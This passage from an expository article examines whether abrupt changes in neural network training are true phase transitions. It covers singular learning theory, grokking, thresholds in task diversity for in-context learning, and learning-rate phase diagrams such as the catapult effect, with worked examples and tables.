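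The switch between two given solutions happens at a fixed n*, so more data doesn't sharpen it. Ignoring constants, the odds change by a factor of e when n changes by a fraction 1/(Δλ(ln n* − 1)) of n*, where Δλ is the gap in complexity. For the two polygons, this fraction is about 13%. With the same n* and a complexity gap of 150, it would be about 0.13%. A true discontinuity in n would therefore need a limit in which the complexity gap grows, for example with the size of the network.

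### Falling loss and rising complexity

Chen and colleagues trained their models by gradient descent on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, in batches of 20. They started the runs near a four-sided solution, which made training more likely to pass through several others, and continued for 4,500 passes over the data, or 225,000 steps. The loss levelled off at values matching those of known polygon solutions and dropped suddenly from one to the next.

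Chen and colleagues also estimated λ during training by letting the weights wander with added noise around their current position and measuring how much the loss rose. Each drop in loss came with a jump in the estimate, a pattern they call opposing staircases. Fewer than ten of the 30 seeds had a transition. In a second experiment, 400 runs started from weights sampled from the posterior for 100 examples. These runs settled on the same kinds of plateau, and the lower plateaus had higher estimates of λ. For the most degenerate solutions the estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true λ, but Chen and colleagues argue that the estimates still ordered the solutions correctly.

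From this they propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that when training jumps from one solution to another, the posterior's ranking of those two solutions reverses at some sample size. A reversal in the posterior doesn't have to come with a jump in training, because the two solutions can be too far apart, or separated by too high a barrier, for gradient descent to cross between them.

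The free energy formula gives such a reversal for six of the eight kinds of jump they saw in training. For the other two the analysis is inconclusive, because the reversal would come at small n, where the poorly known constants matter most. The evidence for the six is limited, because it comes mainly from the formula. The one transition they confirmed by sampling, from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, never appeared in training. For the jump from a four-sided solution to the 5-gon, the formula predicts a reversal at n of about 380, but they consider their classification of samples increasingly uncertain below n = 400.

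Another jump leads from the 5-gon to a variant with a positive bias for the ignored input, which has a loss of 0.0618 and a λ of 8.5. On the paper's scale, these two swap ranks in posterior probability at about 1,600 examples, when the 6-gon is already more than a hundred million times as probable as either. This counts as an antecedent because the hypothesis requires only that two solutions swap ranks, and neither has to be the most probable overall.

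The opposing staircases are also an easy test to pass. If the loss falls and λ rises, the equation for n* automatically has a solution, apart from the effect of the constants. Any learning process that moves from simple solutions to complex ones will pass, including saddle-to-saddle learning in linear networks.

A jump that lowered both the loss and λ would count against the hypothesis, because the new solution would have had the lower free energy at every sample size and the posterior would have had no transition between the two. The exception is a case where the constants favoured the old solution. The formula also implies that each successive jump should reduce the loss by less per unit of λ, provided that the jumps happen in the same order in training as in the posterior. The sequence from the four-sided solution to the 5-gon and then to its variant fits this prediction, because the loss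 fell by about 0.018 per unit of λ in the first jump and 0.005 in the second.

### Sample count is not step count

These training runs used the same 1,000 examples from start to finish, so the posterior didn't change as the network trained. A jump at step 100,000 therefore can't be a transition in the posterior.

Defenders of the link reply that large language models usually see each piece of text only once, so the number of examples seen is the number of steps times the batch size, and the two axes advance together. A jump can still come at a different place on each axis. The wait before a jump in training depends on where training started, as in the two-layer chain, but the posterior does not. The posterior also gives every example equal weight, while a gradient step uses only the current batch. The free energy formula assumes that each solution is the lowest point in its region, so it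 doesn't directly cover a plateau caused by a saddle, which has lower points nearby.

Researchers who use the theory acknowledge this gap. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper that supports the approach, notes that gradient descent does not necessarily find the weights that are most probable under the posterior. According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), there is little reason in advance to expect gradient descent on a fixed dataset to favour singular solutions, although there is growing evidence that it does.

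### Tests in other networks

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, is a natural place to test the one-pass reply because the agent generates new experience at every step. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the free energy formula that replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible. They treated the sample count as the number of steps times the batch size, and predicted that regret would fall in stages while λ rose.

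Their agent was a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in a fixed share of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random, then to head for the corner and pick up the cheese if it was on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs the mean estimate of λ was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

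These results match the prediction and add some support for it, since they come from a much larger network on a different kind of task. But the settings for these 25 runs were chosen to maximize the share of runs that showed two transitions. The staircase measurements also don't locate a critical sample size in the posterior, so they allow only the same weak test as before, and Elliott and colleagues describe the exact relation between the posterior and gradient descent as an open problem. In every run, λ drifted down late in the third stage while the agent's behaviour barely changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as training finding simpler representations of the same policy.

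The evidence from transformers is similar. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) used estimates of λ to divide training into stages, most of which coincided with interpretable changes in the networks' structure and behaviour. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied transformers that first learn a general method for fitting lines to examples in their input and later specialize to the tasks in their training data. They attribute the change to a shifting tradeoff between loss and complexity, and support this with estimates of λ.

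Grokking goes in the opposite direction, from higher to lower λ. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to do addition on a 53-hour clock and averaged the results over 100 seeds. Their estimate of λ, made from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as the networks began to generalize, while training accuracy stayed practically unchanged. On their account, the generalizing solution has lower λ at about the same training loss, so it has higher posterior probability once the dataset is reasonably large. As in the glass account of grokking, the delay before generalization is the time training takes to leave the memorizing solution.

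That account depends more on the measured curve than on the formulas Cullen and colleagues derive. For their network, with 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give a λ of at most about 27,000 for a memorizing solution and about 81,000 for a typical generalizing one, but the account requires the generalizing solution to have the lower λ. The two numbers aren't comparable, because the first treats the input layer as frozen. Cullen and colleagues also warn that trained networks can have a lower λ than the second formula gives.

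Grokking is therefore the most awkward case so far for the antecedent hypothesis, because the loss on new examples and λ fall together. But it doesn't cleanly refute the hypothesis. A memorizing solution depends on which examples the network has seen, so its λ can change with n, and the simple comparison of two fixed solutions doesn't apply. Cullen and colleagues avoid the problem by explicitly not equating sample size with training time. They use the theory to rank solutions for a fixed dataset and attribute the timing of the jump to the dynamics of training.

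A sharper test would use the polygons again and vary the number of examples while keeping the starting weights and the number of steps the same. If the posterior governs the jump from the four-sided solution to the 5-gon, most runs with 100 examples should stay at the four-sided solution, and runs with 1,000 should jump. If both groups jump equally often and at similar steps, the loss surface alone could explain the jump.

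## Thresholds in the amount and variety of training data

Training set size is the closest analogue of temperature in machine learning, because a separate network is trained at each size and can run until it settles. The analogy also has a natural infinite limit, in which the number of input dimensions d and the number of examples go to infinity together at a fixed ratio. That ratio is the control parameter, and d takes the place of the number of spins.

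### Eliminating wrong rules

Physicists began calculating learning curves in this limit around 1990. One of their simplest models is a unit that multiplies each of d inputs by a weight of +1 or −1, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. A "teacher" unit with unknown weights labels random inputs, and a "student" unit has to find weights that reproduce every label. The student starts with 2^d possible sets of weights, and each example rules some out.

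A candidate that disagrees with the teacher on a fraction ε of inputs survives n examples with probability (1 − ε)^n. Write s(ε) for the logarithm of the number of candidates with that error, divided by d. With n = αd examples, the expected number of survivors is about

exp(d·[s(ε) + α·ln(1 − ε)])

For an error of 25%, s is 0.417 and ln(0.75) is −0.288, so the bracket is positive when α is below about 1.45 and negative above it. Candidates with much lower or higher errors are eliminated at a smaller α. By this estimate, the last wrong candidates to be eliminated have an error of about 25%, and after that only the teacher is left, so the student's error jumps from about 0.25 to 0.

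The jump gets sharper as the number of weights grows. For 100 weights, the formula gives about 70 survivors with an error of 25% at α = 1.3, and about 0.01 at α = 1.6. For 1,000 weights, it gives about 10¹⁸ and 10⁻¹⁹. These averages overstate the typical number, because a few uninformative training sets leave huge numbers of survivors. In 1990 Géza Györgyi allowed for this and found a first-order transition at about 1.245 examples per weight.

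If the weights can be any real numbers, some candidates are always arbitrarily close to the teacher, and the error shrinks smoothly, roughly as 1/α, with no jump. The same data can therefore produce a threshold in one model but not in another.

### Position before meaning

*A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024) applies this kind of theory to attention. An attention layer can weight words by their position in the text or by their meaning, and the target in this model mixes the two in proportions set by a parameter ω. The layer learns the positional mechanism below a critical number of training examples per input dimension and the semantic mechanism above it, where its error on new data drops noticeably. A larger ω makes the semantic part of the target harder to detect, so the layer needs more data to learn it.

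The paper compares the training loss of a positional solution and a semantic solution. The preferred mechanism changes where the two losses cross. This resembles a first-order transition, where two minima swap depth, and is similar to the jump in the copying task with softmax attention. It also implies that the solution training reaches near the threshold can depend on where training starts.

### The smallest dataset that groks

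A small transformer learning clock arithmetic memorizes all its training sums within about 500 steps, almost regardless of how many there are. According to *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), it does not generalize if the dataset is below a critical size. At the critical size it generalizes after a long delay, and as the dataset grows further, the time to generalize falls from 3,500 steps to 500.

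*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) repeats the experiment with networks of different widths and finds that wider ones need less data. It builds on work by Varma and colleagues in 2023, who explained the threshold by the size of the weights each solution needs. Memorizing needs larger weights with each extra example, while a general rule needs the same weights however many examples there are. If memorizing adds c to the total weight size per example and the rule needs a total of C, the two are equal at C/c examples, and weight decay favours the rule when there are more examples than that.

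This argument concerns which solution is more efficient at the end of training, but the measured threshold, like the crossings over the training fraction, could partly reflect runs that stopped too early. In a better test, Varma and colleagues took networks that had already grokked and continued training them on fewer examples than the critical size. The networks lost their ability to generalize, which stopping too early can't explain.

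### From known tasks to new ones

Training data can also vary in the number of different tasks it contains. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of up to 16 pairs, each made of an input x with eight components and a number y. Each y is a weighted sum of the components of x, plus noise. The eight weights stay the same throughout a sequence and define its task. For each sequence, the researchers drew a task from a fixed pool and generated new values of x and new noise. They tested the transformers on tasks outside the pool, which the transformers had to infer from the pairs in the sequence.

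The network's possible behavior ranges between two strategies. The memorizing strategy stores every task in the pool and averages them, favoring those that fit the sequence better. Ridge regression ignores the pool and fits the pairs directly, with a mild pull toward zero. Suppose each task has one weight, the pool contains only +1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.25, the value used in the experiments. After one pair with x = 1 and y = 0.5, the memorizing strategy estimates the weight as 0.96 and ridge regression as 0.40. After ten such pairs, the estimates are 1.00 and 0.49. More pairs concentrate the memorizing strategy's average on the wrong task, +1, because the right one isn't in the pool.

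With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the transformer behaved like the memorizing strategy. With more tasks it moved gradually toward ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues describe each of these curves as a smooth crossover. They then trained on two and four times as many sequences without changing the pool size, expecting every network to memorize more. Those with small pools did, but above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, extra training made the network more like ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss.

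The curves for different amounts of training therefore cross, as Binder curves do, with the number of sequences per task in place of the number of spins. Raventós and colleagues infer that the crossover would become a sharp transition with infinitely many sequences per task, but their main comparison spans only a factor of four in the number of sequences, which is a short range for extrapolating to infinity. The curves crossed at the same place when they doubled the number of steps instead of the batch size. For a smaller transformer the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and it didn't move when they trained for four times as long. They also found high loss barriers between networks trained on fewer than 8,192 tasks and one trained on unlimited tasks, but found none when the first network was trained on a large pool, so the two strategies may sit in separate valleys of the loss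 landscape.

Higher weight decay lowered the threshold, while greater depth or width raised it for the smaller transformer. A wider network can therefore need more tasks before it stops memorizing them, even though it needs fewer examples to grok.

### One task per dimension

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, solved a simplified version of this problem. Their network has one layer of linear attention, and its trainable parameters essentially form a d-by-d matrix. The network makes a rough estimate of the task by averaging x·y over the pairs in the sequence. It then multiplies this estimate by the matrix and uses the result to predict the next y. Training is then ordinary linear regression for the entries of the matrix.

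In their limit, d goes to infinity while three ratios stay fixed:

- the number of pairs in a sequence divided by d, because estimating d weights takes about d pairs
- the number of tasks divided by d, written κ, because learning how tasks vary in d dimensions takes about d tasks
- the number of training sequences divided by d², because the matrix has about d² entries

Their order parameter is the error on new tasks minus the error on the training tasks. If there is no noise and the sequences also become very long, with the training set growing alongside them, this gap is 1 − κ for κ below 1 and zero above. The gap arises because a pool of k tasks spans at most k of the d dimensions, and the trained matrix does not use the rest. On average, a fraction 1 − κ of a random new task's squared length lies in these unused dimensions. Once κ reaches 1, the pool spans all d dimensions. The gap is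 continuous at κ = 1, but its slope changes abruptly from −1 to 0, so it is non-analytic there.

Infinite d alone does not produce that kink, because short sequences round it off. When a sequence has few pairs, the estimate of the task is noisy, and the network compensates by shrinking its response. The table gives the average share of a new task that the prediction leaves out, according to their equations, for a noise variance of 0.01 and unlimited training sequences.

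| Pairs per dimension | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | Unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raventós and colleagues used at most two pairs per dimension, and at that ratio nothing special happens at κ = 1. At any fixed sequence length, the change is a crossover even for infinite d, and it becomes a transition only as the sequences get longer.

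Noise makes the order of the limits matter too. It multiplies the gap by a factor that depends on sequence length and the number of training sequences. The paper prints the ratio of these two upside down, judging by its general error formulas. According to those formulas, when κ is below 1, the error on new tasks grows without limit if the sequences lengthen while the training set stays the same size. Lu and colleagues describe this divergence as a peculiarity of training without weight decay. Parts of their derivation are heuristic, but simulations with d between 100 and 140 match it closely.

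The threshold that Raventós and colleagues measured also grows in proportion to dimension. It was roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension. The theory and the experiment agree on the scaling but differ by a factor of 2,000 in the constant. One reason is that the κ = 1 threshold marks where new tasks stop being harder than old ones, while the measured threshold marks where further training stops favouring memorization. The transformers began to depart from the memorizing strategy at about 64 tasks, or κ = 8, which is much closer to the theory. Another reason is that a deep transformer can store thousands of tasks, whereas a single matrix of d² entries cannot carry out the memorizing strategy.

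The same model has a threshold in the amount of data at d² training sequences, where the matrix has just enough entries to fit every sequence exactly, noise included. Let τ be the number of sequences divided by d², and ρ the noise variance. For long sequences and many tasks, the error is 1 − τ + ρ/(1 − τ) below τ = 1 and ρτ/(τ − 1) above it. With ρ = 0.01, the error is 0.20 at τ = 0.9, about 1.0 at τ = 0.99 and τ = 1.01, and 0.02 at τ = 2. Just below the threshold, more data increases the error, a pattern called double descent. Without weight decay, the error is infinite at τ = 1. Increasing the weight decay flattens the peak.

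In practice tasks aren't spread evenly over all directions. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to training and test tasks that each favour some directions over others. The error splits into a general part and a part that depends on how well the two sets of favoured directions match. The error falls as κ grows if they match well, but it can rise if they match badly, because with more training tasks the network learns more precisely which directions to neglect. The geometric argument also suggests that if all the training tasks lay in a smaller number of dimensions, that number would replace d in the threshold.

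### A race and a capacity limit

The boundary between memorizing and generalizing may be two boundaries with different causes. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* examines two-layer transformers trained on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence is generated by a Markov chain, a table that gives the probability of each symbol based on the one before it, and the number of chains in the training data varies. The network can memorize by recognizing which chain produced a sequence and recalling its probabilities, or generalize by using an induction head to count what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol.

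With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorized and never formed an induction head. Among 64 seeds at 94 chains, some runs formed one early and others still had none after 50,000 steps. The paper attributes this split to a race between mechanisms, in which whichever gets ahead receives most of the later gradient, although the two clusters resemble coexistence at a first-order transition. Two interventions support the race explanation. Slowing the learning of the induction head, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the number of chains at the boundary. Telling the network which chain it was reading, which speeds up memorization, raised the number tenfold. The first result rules out a boundary between settled states, because such a boundary wouldn't move when only the learning speed changed.

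Above 94 chains, the network generalized first and memorized later. The delay grew with the number of chains K, and the paper fits it with a formula proportional to (7,000 − K)^(−2), plus an offset. If the fit is right, a network trained on more than about 7,000 chains never memorizes, however long it trains, so this second threshold would be a property of the network's final state. The paper suggests that this happens because the network runs out of capacity to store chains. In a simplified model of the memorizing mechanism, the equivalent threshold grew roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions available to represent the chain's identity. Removing a hidden layer from the part that recalls the probabilities lowered the threshold tenfold.

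The number 7,000 and the exponent 2 come from a curve fitted to medians of four seeds. By that formula, the diverging part of the wait is 4 times as long at 4,000 chains as at 1,000, 36 times as long at 6,000, and 3,600 times as long at 6,900. Nobody can train networks long enough to follow the curve close to its divergence, so it would be hard to rule out that the wait grows steeply but stays finite. A separate estimate of about 5,000 comes from extrapolating the share of chains that the network memorizes down to the point where it reaches zero. The paper calls the two estimates consistent, but they make opposite predictions for a network trained on 6,000 chains.

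### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch without a capacity limit. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of the memorizing and generalizing strategies. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

γ·N^(1−a)·ΔL − ΔK

where N is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing strategy's training loss is. ΔK is how much more complex it is, estimated by compressing the code and stored data for each strategy and raising the compressed sizes to a fitted power. The constant γ and the exponent a are fitted too. Early in training the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. Evidence accumulates with N until memorizing wins. A larger pool makes memorizing more complex, so the switch comes later.

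With three fitted constants per setting, the formula reproduced the behaviour of networks across many pool sizes and training times, in regression, classification and a task of guessing the contents of an urn. Its average agreement scores were between 0.92 and 0.97. The formula is better supported as a description of this behaviour than as an explanation of it. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that compressed size is only a crude measure of what is complex for a transformer. The fitted complexity penalty also changes with the network's width.

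Because the odds vary smoothly with N and with the number of tasks, the formula gives a rapid but continuous change, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "crossover-like". The change is steeper when the complexity gap is larger. If evidence grows as the square root of N, raising the weight on memorizing from 10% to 90% takes about 2.4 times as much training when the gap is 10, 9% more when it is 100, and 0.9% more when it is 1,000. Like the switch between two solutions in the posterior, the change becomes a jump only in a limit where the complexity gap itself grows, for example with the number of tasks.

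This account conflicts with the extrapolation by Raventós and colleagues, who report that beyond the threshold more training only improves generalization. In the urn task, even networks trained on very many tasks drifted slowly back toward memorizing. The account also differs from the capacity account, on which the wait is infinite from about 7,000 chains. The formula makes the wait infinite only when the two strategies have equal training loss. With a finite pool the memorizing strategy always has at least a slight advantage, so the wait is always finite. The dispute is hard to settle by training for longer, because a very slow drift looks like no drift for most of a run. In Wurgaft and colleagues' last few measurements, memorization progressed more slowly than they had predicted. Widening the network while holding the pool fixed might be more informative, because a capacity limit should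 then rise quickly.

### Boundaries drawn by a cut-off

Some boundaries in diagrams of data exist only because researchers chose a cutoff. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied both the number of training tasks and how much they differed. Each task was a direction in ten dimensions, and the training tasks all lay within a chosen angle of one fixed direction. They trained 480 networks, covering 12 angles and ten numbers of training tasks from 4 to 2,048. Their diagram has three regions, in which networks fail on all new tasks, succeed only on new tasks within the angle, or succeed on all new tasks. The diagram counts a network as successful if its loss is below 0.01.

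If the loss falls gradually, such a line is arbitrary because its position depends on the cut-off. For example, if the loss were inversely proportional to the number of tasks, changing the cut-off from 0.01 to 0.001 would move the line by a factor of ten, or more than three steps on a grid where each pool is twice the size of the last. At a true jump, both cut-offs would give the same line. Once the networks are trained, redrawing the diagram with several cut-offs takes almost no extra work.

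Their evidence for a change with angle is better than the diagram alone, because it doesn't depend on the cut-off. With noiseless data, networks trained on angles of at least about 120° performed about equally well on tasks in every direction, while those trained on smaller angles did worse outside the training region. With noise, the change came at about 135°. However, the unseen region is smaller than these angles suggest, because most directions in ten dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. Tasks within 120° cover about 94% of all directions, and tasks within 135° cover more than 99%.

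The boundary at 94 chains also depends on a cut-off, 0.45 on a measure of induction-head strength. The choice of cut-off matters less here because runs near the boundary ended up well above or well below 0.45, so any similar value would give nearly the same boundary.

| Boundary | What fixes its position | What would move it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.245 examples per weight | A calculation for infinitely many weights | A different kind of weight |
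| κ = 1 in Lu and colleagues | A calculation for infinite dimension and sequence length | Tasks confined to fewer dimensions |
| 16,384 to 32,768 tasks in Raventós and colleagues | A crossing of measured curves | Dimension, weight decay, model size |
| 94 chains | A race, read off with a cut-off | The speed at which either mechanism forms |
| 7,000 chains | A fitted divergence | Storage capacity; a different fitting formula |
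| Three regions in Goddard and colleagues | A loss of 0.01 | A different cut-off, if the loss changes gradually |

A "phase diagram" can also show lines where two methods perform equally well. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two attention networks on nonlinear tasks. One applies a fixed transformation to its inputs before attention, and the other learns a transformation after attention. The phase diagrams show which network has the lower error for a given number of tasks, training sequences and pairs per sequence. Neither network has to change its behaviour at the line where their errors are equal. The paper also proves a result about thresholds in a limit, for networks with plentiful training data and tasks. The network with the fixed transformation learns the target in stages, and needs about d^k pairs per sequence to recover the target's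 degree-k component. The network that learns its transformation has a single transition, at a number of pairs proportional to d, where it can use all the components at once.

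## Boundaries in hyperparameter diagrams

The cut-off problem in diagrams of data also arises when both axes are training settings. To make such a diagram, often called a phase diagram, an experimenter chooses two hyperparameters, such as learning rate and network width, and trains a network for each combination on a grid. The experimenter then labels each run by its outcome, such as "converged" or "diverged", and colours the grid by label. The diagram resembles a chart of ice, water and steam against temperature and pressure.

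A line between two colours may mark a setting at which the outcome becomes non-analytic in some limit, or a change that is steep but smooth. The labelling rule alone may also produce a line, just as a 500-metre contour on a map can cross an even slope. The learning rate is the best-understood hyperparameter because much of its diagram follows from a calculation with one or two weights.

### Gradient descent on a parabola

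Suppose the loss is ½λx², a parabola with curvature λ and its minimum at x = 0. The slope at x is λx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Every step multiplies the distance from the minimum by the same factor. The distance shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, so η must be below 2/λ. With a curvature of 4, the limit is 0.5. A learning rate of 0.1 gives a factor of 0.6. A learning rate of 0.4 gives −0.6, so x jumps across the minimum at every step but still gets closer. A learning rate of 0.6 gives −1.4, so each jump lands farther away.

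Near a minimum, the loss of a network with many weights is approximately a parabola along each eigenvector of its second-derivative matrix. The stability condition must hold for every parabola, and as the learning rate rises, it fails first for the steepest one. The curvature of that parabola is called the sharpness, so the stability limit is a learning rate of 2/sharpness. Like the boundary at a learning rate of 2 in the linear teacher-student model, this limit is a true discontinuity only after infinitely many steps, and it can occur with a single weight.

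When the loss is not a parabola, crossing the limit need not send the weights to infinity. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* studies the loss (u² − 1)²/4, which has minima at u = 1 and u = −1, each with curvature 2. When ηλ is just above 2, u settles into alternating between two values. It cycles through four values once ηλ reaches about 2.48, and through eight near 2.58. Above about 2.62, the paper finds no repeating cycle of up to 64 steps. Each of these changes is a bifurcation, and the change in long-run behavior is sharp even though the system has only one weight.

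### A loss that rises before it falls

With two weights, a run can start where the learning rate is too large and still converge. For the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the minima form the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and the sharpness at each minimum is w₁² + w₂². The sharpness is smallest, at 2, when both weights are 1, and it grows as they become more unequal. With a learning rate of 0.95, the stability limit is a sharpness of 2/0.95, or about 2.11, so gradient descent can settle only where the weights are nearly equal. Here is a run from w₁ = 1.6 and w₂ = 0.4.

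| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Loss | w₁² + w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.065 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 0.95 | 0.208 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 1.16 | −0.12 | 0.645 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.013 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.015 | 1.67 |
| End | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0 | 2.01 |

The loss rises tenfold in two steps, and the run then settles at a flatter minimum than the ones near its start. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* gives the same example from a nearby starting point and compares the run to a ball thrown out of the stiff end of a valley.

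This happens because each step multiplies the difference w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²e², where e is the error w₁w₂ − 1. Very small steps leave the difference almost unchanged, so a slow descent from the same start keeps it at 2.4 and ends at a sharpness of about 3.12. Large steps can change it substantially, as *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) also points out. In the third step of the table, the error is −1.14 and the difference falls from 1.32 to −0.22. The overshooting makes the weights nearly equal, which lowers the curvature until the learning rate is no longer too large.

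### Three regimes in a wide network

In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues call this the catapult effect and solve it for a linear network with one hidden layer of n units. The network trains on a single example with an input of 1 and a target of 0. Let f be its output, so that the loss is f²/2, and let λ be the sum of all its squared weights divided by n, which measures the curvature. One step of gradient descent changes them exactly as follows:

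f becomes (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)·f

λ becomes λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

At the start, f² and λ are of order 1 at any width, so in a wide network the terms divided by n are tiny and f behaves as it would on a parabola. In the lazy phase, the learning rate η is below 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial curvature, and f shrinks to zero within a few steps while λ barely changes. In the catapult phase, η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, and f grows until f² is comparable to n. The terms divided by n are then large enough to change λ, which falls because ηλ is below 4. Once ηλ has dropped below 2, f can shrink to zero. If η is above 4/λ₀, λ rises instead and training diverges.

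For example, suppose a network has 1,000 hidden units, an initial curvature of 2 and an initial output of 1, and is trained with a learning rate of 1.5. The output roughly doubles in size at each of the first few steps, and the loss climbs from 0.5 to about 185 at step 5. The curvature ends near 0.12, far below the limit of 2/1.5, or about 1.33.

The boundary at 2/λ₀ is sharp only in an unusual limit. In the standard infinite-width limit, the number of steps stays fixed while n goes to infinity. The terms divided by n then vanish, so λ never changes, training diverges at every learning rate above 2/λ₀, and there is no catapult phase. In a finite network, f² needs about ln √n / ln(ηλ₀ − 1) steps to reach the size of n. This takes five steps in the example and would take ten with a million units. Lewkowycz and colleagues therefore let the number of steps grow in proportion to ln n as the width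 grows. The output then always has time to become large enough to change λ, which gives the final curvature its non-analytic point at 2/λ₀. The diagram therefore has two regions if the number of steps stays fixed as the width grows, and three if it grows in proportion to ln n.

The behaviour near this boundary looks like a continuous transition. If ηλ₀ is 2 − ε, the output shrinks by a fraction ε per step, and if it is 2 + ε, the output at first grows by that fraction. Either way, the time to converge grows as 1/ε, an effect called critical slowing down. In a network with 16,000 hidden units, Lewkowycz and colleagues measured exponents close to the predicted −1 on both sides. The final curvature is continuous across the boundary, with a kink at η = 2/λ₀. Iterating the two equations for a very wide network with ηλ₀ = 2.2 gives a final curvature of about 0.8λ₀, and closer to the boundary the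 drop shrinks in proportion to ε.

The equations hold only for the linear network, so its boundaries are predictions for other networks. In a network with three hidden layers and in a Wide ResNet, an image classifier, the early curvature stayed constant at learning rates below 2/λ₀ and fell to less than 2/η at higher rates, although in the Wide ResNet it first rose. The loss spike took fewer than ten steps. The upper boundary was close to the predicted 4/λ₀ for tanh networks but about 12/λ₀ for ReLU networks, where 12 is an empirical fit. Above 12/λ₀, a small ReLU network trained on one example did not diverge; its units switched off and its output went to zero. A diagram that labelled runs only by whether the loss stayed finite would show that failed network as trainable.

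### Depth, width and batch size

Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, extended the diagram to networks of different depths and widths. They wrote the learning rate as c/λ₀, where λ₀ now means the sharpness at the start of training, and increased c in steps of about 7%. They averaged each boundary over ten random initializations. The table gives their rules for the boundaries and the values for two image classifiers trained for ten steps.

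| Boundary | Rule | 5 layers, width 512 | 10 layers, width 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss catapult | Smallest c at which the loss rises above its starting value | 2.82 | 36.75 |
| Sharpness catapult | Smallest c at which the sharpness rises above its starting value | 5.65 | 39.39 |
| Divergence | Largest c at which the loss stays below a fixed ceiling | 17.14 | 48.50 |

For a fourth boundary, they measured the sharpness somewhat later, after about 200/c steps, when it had settled, and plotted its average against c. The boundary is where this curve bends downward most strongly. With a squared-error loss, the boundary stayed near c = 2 at every depth and width they tried.

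In very wide networks the loss catapult also begins near c = 2, as the solvable model predicts. In deeper or narrower networks it begins at a larger c, and a new region appears where the sharpness drops substantially but the loss never rises. The term η²f²/n in the solvable model helps explain this, because it is positive and counteracts the overshoot when the network is narrow. According to Kalra and Barkeshli's formula for the first step, the average loss rises only when ηλ₀ exceeds about 2.09 at width 10 and 2.38 at width 2.

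The position of the loss boundary also depends on the network's initialization. With the initial output set to zero, the loss began to rise near c = 2 at every depth and width, and the new region disappeared.

The evidence for a rounded phase transition is strongest for the boundary based on the bend, because the theory predicts a kink there. The bend also gets broader as networks become deeper or narrower, which is expected if the kink exists only in the wide limit. But Kalra and Barkeshli did not run a scaling test like the ones for the grokking boundary, so how the bend sharpens with width is still unknown.

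The divergence boundary depends more on the rule that defines it. The rule labels a run as divergent if its loss exceeds 100,000, but the peak loss of a catapult grows with width. The peak of 185 with 1,000 units would become something like 185,000 with a million, and the rule would then label the run as divergent although it would soon recover. This makes no practical difference in the experiments, where the fully connected networks have a width of at most 2,048.

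To check whether a catapult carries the network into a different valley, they also computed the loss along the straight line between its weights before and after. In the wider classifier, the loss along this line rose above its starting value only at c = 5.65 and above, while the catapult began at about half that. For learning rates in between, the run ended in the same valley it had started in, which is another difference from a first-order transition.

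Gradients from small batches are noisy, and with smaller batches the bend near c = 2 became lower and wider. The noise also moved a boundary without changing the mechanism behind it. Cutting the batch size from 512 to 128 made the sharpness catapult appear to begin at lower learning rates in some networks, because random fluctuations had pushed the sharpness slightly above its starting value and the rule counts any rise, however small. In their experiments with zero initial output, they ignored increases of less than 5%. This is a sensible correction, but it adds another cut-off.

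### Training that moves to the limit

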